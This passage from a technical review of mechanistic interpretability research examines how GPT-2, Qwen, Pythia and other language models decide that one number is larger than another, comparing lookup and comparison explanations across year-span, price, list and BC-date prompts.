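Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and each f increases nonlinearly with its number. Each pair of numbers is therefore a point on a two-dimensional plane. The vectors for individual numbers form a curve, as they do in GPT-2, but in the interventions, moving along one straight direction was enough to change the answer.

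Hindupur and colleagues then searched the 37,888 neurons of MLPs 14 and 15 and identified 12 that mattered whichever number they changed. Of the six in MLP 14, some compare the numbers only when both fall within a limited range, while others detect which range the numbers are in. The six in MLP 15 combine these signals and respond to which number is larger across the whole range. Together they write the answer along a single direction. Holding the 12 neurons at their original activations made copying the size directions much less effective.

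Changing the size directions was enough to change Qwen's answer in these experiments, but this does not show that Qwen needs those directions. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also solve the task in other ways. The alignment search could also have found a shortcut that the model does not normally use, although the matching attention head and neurons make this less likely.

The result does not carry over directly to GPT-2. In Qwen's task, both numbers are in the prompt, and the model only has to decide which is larger before copying it. GPT-2 has to score every possible end year, so a single yes-or-no signal would not be enough. GPT-2 also has one token for each two-digit number, so it could learn a separate response to each, whereas Qwen receives the digits separately and has to combine them to get the number's size.

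Researchers could still use distributed alignment search to look for a size direction in the input to GPT-2's MLP 8 (own suggestion), but they would have to test it on start years left out of training. A direction that Hindupur and colleagues trained on 16 examples succeeded on all of them but on only 69% of new ones. GPT-2's task has just 97 start years to divide between training and testing.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

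Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic. Each type of heuristic contributes only part of the answer. Removing all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the prompts that heuristic applies to.

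Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But the matching neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer on the prompts it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. At every checkpoint, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier, more general method.

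They describe the rules themselves as memorised. They also warn that researchers chose the rule types by looking for patterns people can recognise, and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

Later studies describe more structure in how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for each digit position. In a wide range of models, including some that read numbers one digit at a time, intervening on one group changed only the corresponding digit of the answer. The paper argues that models therefore do more than apply heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), propose that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by operating on that helix.

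*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) supports the view that the rules are partial. When three models add numbers from left to right, they seem to use only the digits one place to the right to predict a carry. They do poorly on sums such as 147 + 255, where the tens digits add to 9 and so carry only if the units do.

These studies disagree partly about what counts as an algorithm. Rules that each cover a small part of a problem can produce a general method if they fit together properly. For two-digit years, 20 simple rules are enough (own example):

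- Ten rules respond to the start year's first digit. If it is 3, the rule adds 2 to the score of every end year from 40 onwards and 1 to those from 30 to 39.
- Ten rules respond to its last digit. If it is 2, the rule adds 0.5 to every end year with a last digit above 2.

For start year 32, end years 33 to 39 score 1.5 and later ones score 2 or 2.5. Years 30 to 32 score 1, and earlier ones score 0 or 0.5. A threshold between 1 and 1.5 separates valid from invalid end years, and the same threshold works for every start year.

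None of these rules compares two entire numbers. But a model using them could place the cutoff for a start year missing from its training text, which a per-year lookup could not do, as long as it had learned the rules for both of that year's digits from other years. Goodfire's range and last-digit features could be parts of such a method in GPT-2, but this remains untested.

In Qwen, local rules together make up a comparison. Six of its 12 comparison neurons work only within limited ranges, but the model gets every two-digit pair right, and changing a number's size along one direction changes the answer. Researchers who saw only the local neurons might have mistaken them for entries in a table, and they could make the same mistake with the range-limited units in GPT-2.

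The pattern of GPT-2's errors might provide some evidence, because its cutoff is much weaker on some prompts than on others. If the cutoffs depended on one smooth measure of size, their sharpness should change gradually from one start year to the next. Sudden changes at particular start years, such as those where the first digit changes, would suggest that separate rules apply on either side (own inference).

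## What happens when the number is a price, a list item, a BC date or the end of a span?

GPT-2's top prediction on the standard template is always valid, so prompts on which it sometimes fails can reveal more. Hanna and colleagues tried several prompts that change what the numbers mean. As in the year-span task, each prompt contains a two-digit token YY, and the model has to predict a two-digit number.

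| Prompt | GPT-2's prediction | Recovery with the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY, correct | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | above YY, correct | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY, correct | 67.8% |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | on both sides of YY | other components |
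| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | near 03, not the exact answer 05 | other components |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | always YY | other components |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | above YY, wrong | over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | above YY, wrong | over 90% |

Recovery is the share of GPT-2's performance that remains when only the year-span circuit receives the true number. On the standard template, recovery was 89.5%. Hanna and colleagues describe these experiments as mainly qualitative and do not report a probability difference for every prompt.

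### Prompts on which the circuit gives valid answers

GPT-2 reached a probability difference of at least 69% on the "started… ended" prompt, the price prompt and the rising list. The "started… ended" prompt paraphrases the standard template, and GPT-2 should succeed on it with either a comparison mechanism or a per-year lookup, provided the attention heads still deliver YY to the late MLPs. The circuit's recovery on this prompt is 98.8%, higher than on the standard template, so the circuit does not depend on the words "lasted from".

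The price prompt uses 20 nouns, including necklace, painting, fridge and plant. GPT-2 could succeed on it with either a comparison mechanism or a per-year lookup, because the price contains the same two-digit token as a year. Its success is still evidence against a narrower lookup that responds to "32" only in sentences about dates (own inference).

Even that conclusion needs some caution, because every price in the test begins with 17 and so looks like a year. Writers also tend to put a comma in prices of this size, as in $1,732, so GPT-2 may have treated the numbers partly as dates despite the dollar signs. A price such as 2632 dollars would be a better test, as long as GPT-2 splits it into two-digit tokens (own suggestion).

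On the rising list, the original circuit recovered only about two thirds of GPT-2's performance. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on two more attention heads, a7.h11 and a6.h1. Adding these three components raised recovery to 90.3%. They might carry information to the later layers that the list is rising, or they might provide a second route for YY (own inference). Either way, they act before MLPs 8 to 11, so the result does not show whether those layers turn YY into a cutoff by comparison or by lookup. Both methods would make numbers above YY more likely once YY reached those layers.

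The appendix of the 2023 paper is inconsistent with its main text about these prompts. It puts recovery above 90% for both the "started… ended" prompt and the price prompt, while the main text gives 88.9% for prices. Its caption for the probability heatmaps lists "The [noun] happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17" in place of the price prompt. The appendix also gives the second task a probability difference of 75%, "as opposed to 90%". The 75% could belong to either prompt, and the 90% does not match the 81.7% that the main text reports for the standard template. GPT-2 favours larger numbers on all these prompts, but small differences between their scores are not reliable.

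### Falling lists, equal steps and "is smaller than"

In the falling list, the final token fixes the century at 16, so the next number should be below YY. GPT-2 instead spread its probability roughly symmetrically around YY according to the main text, or roughly uniformly according to the appendix. It no longer preferred larger numbers, but the list did not lead it to prefer smaller ones.

A comparison mechanism could handle a falling list with a small change. In the two-neuron bell curve, lowering the second neuron's activation by 20 would move the centre from ten years after the start year to ten years before it, at least for start years above 10 (own example). A per-year lookup that stores only larger numbers has no entries for smaller ones, so GPT-2 would need a second table.

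GPT-2's failure therefore slightly favors a lookup over a comparison. However, a comparison mechanism would also fail if its output patterns only promoted larger numbers, and GPT-2's training may have done little to encourage anything else. The evidence is also indirect, because path patching showed that GPT-2 used an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for this list, so the prompt did not test what the year-span circuit can do.

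The list in steps of two has an exact answer, 05. Hanna and colleagues also tried other final numbers, always with a step larger than 1, and changed the step size where necessary to avoid 1700, which is a single token. According to the main text, GPT-2 again spread its probability around the last number, but according to the appendix, it often predicted YY + 1. Neither a greater-than comparison nor a per-year lookup would single out 05, because both would make the whole range above 03 more likely.

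A prediction of YY + 1 would be typical of successor heads, which are attention heads that make the next item in an ordered sequence more likely. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* notes that earlier researchers found such heads in GPT-2 small. Successor heads could be among the other components that GPT-2 used here (own inference).

The greater-than circuit could have solved "17YY is smaller than 17", since any number above YY would make the sentence true. The comparison and lookup designs both predict success if the circuit is active. GPT-2 always predicted YY, so it did not use a circuit that would have helped. Copying by induction heads would produce this answer. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Here the current token is 17, and the token after the earlier 17 is YY (own inference).

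### Lists in random order

Hanna and colleagues also gave GPT-2 lists of random four-digit numbers from one century, followed by that century's token. Any two-digit number could reasonably come next. After short lists, GPT-2 mostly predicted numbers larger than the last item. The share of smaller numbers rose smoothly with list length and reached 50% by 20 items, as expected if the prediction did not depend on the last item (own inference).

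In their circuit analysis, the year-span circuit also produced this preference for larger numbers. A comparison mechanism and a per-year lookup would both produce it whenever the circuit was active, so the fading does not distinguish them. It does suggest that context adjusts the circuit's activity gradually. A random list of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of being in ascending order (own calculation). If GPT-2 used the circuit only for lists that had been ascending so far, the preference should vanish after a few items, not fade over 20.

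### The circuit on reversed spans and BC dates

The reversed prompt differs from the "started… ended" prompt only in the order of its two verbs. If a war ended in 1732, it must have started in 1732 or earlier, but GPT-2 predicts numbers above 32 for both prompts. It therefore seems to make little use of the verbs' order. Writers usually give the start of an event before its end, so a model that ignores this order would seldom make a mistake on ordinary text (own inference).

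BC years count down, so a war that began in 732 BC should end in a year with a smaller number. GPT-2 instead predicts larger numbers, as it does with the reversed spans, although the preference is weaker. The prompt does not say that the second year is also BC, so GPT-2 could be predicting AD 750, but that war would have lasted nearly 1,500 years (own calculation).

These wrong answers come from the year-span circuit itself. It recovers more than 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on both prompts, and its most influential components resemble those on the standard template. Hanna and colleagues scored the prompts as less-than tasks, so a component that favours larger numbers lowers the score. The score improved when they replaced the signals from circuit components with signals from the 01-input. In the appendix, they write that GPT-2 completed both tasks "successfully", but under a heading for tasks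 completed incorrectly. They probably mean that the greater-than pattern was clear, not that the answers were right (own inference).

A per-year lookup would produce these errors if the context activated it in the wrong place, since an entry for 32 makes 33 and later years more likely whatever the sentence means. A comparison mechanism would make the same errors unless it also received a signal that the span runs backwards, just as a person who compares numbers perfectly would answer wrongly after misreading "ended" as "started". The errors therefore show that GPT-2 uses the circuit in the wrong contexts, but not how the circuit sets its cutoff.

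Reversing the direction of a list makes GPT-2 switch to other components, but reversing the verbs in a sentence does not. GPT-2 thus has some ability to detect the direction of a series from the numbers, even though it does not use the corresponding information in the words (own inference).

### Number formats that the 2023 prompts leave out

Every prompt in the table supplies YY as a two-digit token and requires a two-digit answer. The numbers are all plausible four-digit years except in the BC prompt, which is the only one Hanna and colleagues tested with a different number of digits. They did not test the circuit on number words, decimals or start years that are a single token.

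One of their experiments did allow single-token years as answers. They removed the final century token from the standard template, so the prompt ended in "to the year" and GPT-2 could predict either a century token or a whole year such as 1800. It gave 89% of its probability to valid continuations, which they defined as a century at least as large as the original or a whole year no earlier than the start year. This is weak evidence of a comparison, because repeating the century always counts as valid. A model that only copied "17" after a prompt with 1732 would score 100% (own inference).

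Testing start years that are a single token, such as 1914, would be more informative. A lookup keyed to two-digit tokens has no entry for these years, as with number words, but a comparison mechanism could still work. Failure on many such years would suggest that the circuit depends on two-digit tokens, but success would not settle whether it compares or looks up, since GPT-2 could have a separate table for whole-year tokens (own inference).

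Decimals could test whether the model uses the whole number or only its last token. Suppose a prompt says that a temperature rose from 3.32 to "3." and stops there (own example). The digit 4 would be a valid continuation because 3.4 is larger than 3.32, even though 4 is smaller than 32. A mechanism that uses the size of the whole number should make 4 more likely. A lookup keyed to "32" should make tokens such as 33 and 50 more likely, and so should a comparison that uses only the size of the two-digit token.

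The 2023 study also did not test whether the same neurons produce the cutoff on different prompts. Because the recovery test treats each MLP as a whole, recovery would still be high if GPT-2 used one group of MLP 10's neurons for years and another for prices. Researchers could rank the neurons separately on each prompt and compare the rankings. They could also give only the top 200 year-span neurons the true price and measure how much of the cutoff remains (own suggestion). Shared neurons would suggest one mechanism for both contexts, although that mechanism could be a comparison or a lookup table of two-digit tokens.

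### The year-span task in newer models

Several later studies use the standard template with other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, all of which nearly always rank a valid year first. For each model, it selected the five attention heads whose attention from the last token most favored the start year over other positions, and replaced their outputs with averages.

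This lowered the share of valid top predictions by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 4.6 in OLMoE and only 0.6 in OLMo 1B. In OLMo 1B, the average gap between the logits of valid and invalid years still shrank from 5.0 to about 3. Replacing eight heads that attend to the preceding token lowered OLMoE's share slightly more, by 6.0 points. The three models thus reach the same accuracy while depending on different heads. The study did not examine MLP neurons, so it provides no evidence that these models share GPT-2's method for placing the cutoff.

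It also tested the models on lists that move one step at a time through days, months, ordinals or the numbers from 1 to 99. The models predicted the next item correctly 76% to 81% of the time. Among newer tests, this is the closest to GPT-2's list with an exact answer, but it did not include steps of two or decreasing lists.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the year-span task over the training of three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In a band of early layers, they replaced the internal vector at the start-year token with the vector from a prompt with a different start year. In the fully trained models, this lowered the probability difference by 67 to 74 percentage points.

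One would expect a drop of that size if the cutoff moved to the replacement year. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 17 years after a random wrong start year would score about 16% on average against the true start year. From a starting score of 85% to 90%, that would be a drop of 69 to 74 points (own calculation). Both a comparison and a lookup predict this, because the experiment replaces the entire start-year vector, not just its size.

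Early in training, the same replacement had the opposite effect. At step 1,000 of 143,000, it raised the probability difference by 8, 10 and 32 points in the three models, from smallest to largest, so the true start year was making their predictions worse. Valid years received more probability than invalid ones on only 32% of prompts in the smallest model and 27% in the largest, but already on 55% in the 410-million-parameter model.

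Copying could explain this. A model that copies YY gives probability to an invalid year, while one that copies a random replacement year will often name a later, valid one (own inference). Dahiya and Blondin found heads that copied the wrong name in a task with people's names, but they did not run the same tests on years. If the explanation is right, Pythia first learned to repeat the start year and only afterward learned to name a later one. GPT-2's response to "17YY is smaller than 17" resembles that early stage.

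*What Survives Distillation?* reports that DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 small with 6 layers instead of 12, keeps 87.7% of the greater-than performance. This figure is based on the total probability of valid years, so it does not measure how sharp the cutoff is between valid and invalid years.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 small scored 100% on the standard prompts, while Llama-3-8B scored 0%, producing blank space instead of a year. Llama 3 does not split years into two-digit tokens, so it has probably never seen one such token directly after another. Its score therefore reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the tokeniser, and does not show that Llama 3 is unable to continue a year span.

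Another recent variant, from *Certified Circuits* (2026), uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" but counts only the next year, 1800, as correct. It uses 1840 as the wrong alternative, although 1840 is also a valid end year. A harder version inserts irrelevant text just before the answer. These prompts test whether a circuit finds the exact next year despite distractions, so they provide little information about greater-than.

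### Mixed notation, units and reversed time

Newer models can have information about a number's size without using it in their answers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to pick the larger of two numbers, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger model, reached 94%. When both numbers had the same notation, the models were always right.

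A linear classifier trained on the open models' internal vectors identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases, far more often than the models' own answers did. In Mistral 7B, a linear probe could also estimate the size of numbers in both notations, with a typical error of 2.3%. Mistral 7B and Llama-2-7B almost always named the second number, whatever its size.

The representation of size depended partly on notation. A probe trained only on ordinary numbers explained 56% of the variation in the sizes of numbers in scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 34%. A probe trained on both explained more than 99.8%. The two notations therefore share a direction that tracks size, but training on one notation alone does not reliably find it (own inference). Similarly, a size direction fitted only to two-digit tokens in GPT-2 might fail on "thirty-two" even if the model represented both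 forms by size.

Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether changing the size information changes the answer, so they cannot show how the models use it. Fine-tuning on mixed-notation questions raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding a training objective that rewarded a clear internal ranking raised it to 95%. This suggests that before fine-tuning, the models had much of the necessary information but did not connect it to their answers. If GPT-2 failed on number words, the cause could be the same, so the failure alone would not prove that it relies on a lookup.

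*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied how two newer models, Qwen3 and Olmo3, compare decimal quantities with units such as millimetres and kilograms. Qwen3 splits most numbers into single characters, while Olmo3 mainly uses groups of three digits. The two models still showed similar patterns, so the patterns are less likely to depend on one tokeniser. But every number had exactly three digits after the decimal point, so the study did not test pairs like 3.4 and 3.32, where the shorter number is larger.

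No published study appears to have repeated the reversed-span or BC prompts in a newer model. It is therefore unclear whether newer models still predict a later year after "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", or which components they would use. The nearest evidence is from *ChronoSense* (2025), which asked language models true-or-false questions about when events began and ended, such as whether one event finished before another started. Its examples of wrong answers include one that confuses start and end years. However, those questions give the model the dates and ask it to judge a statement about them, so an error there may not have the same cause as GPT-2's.
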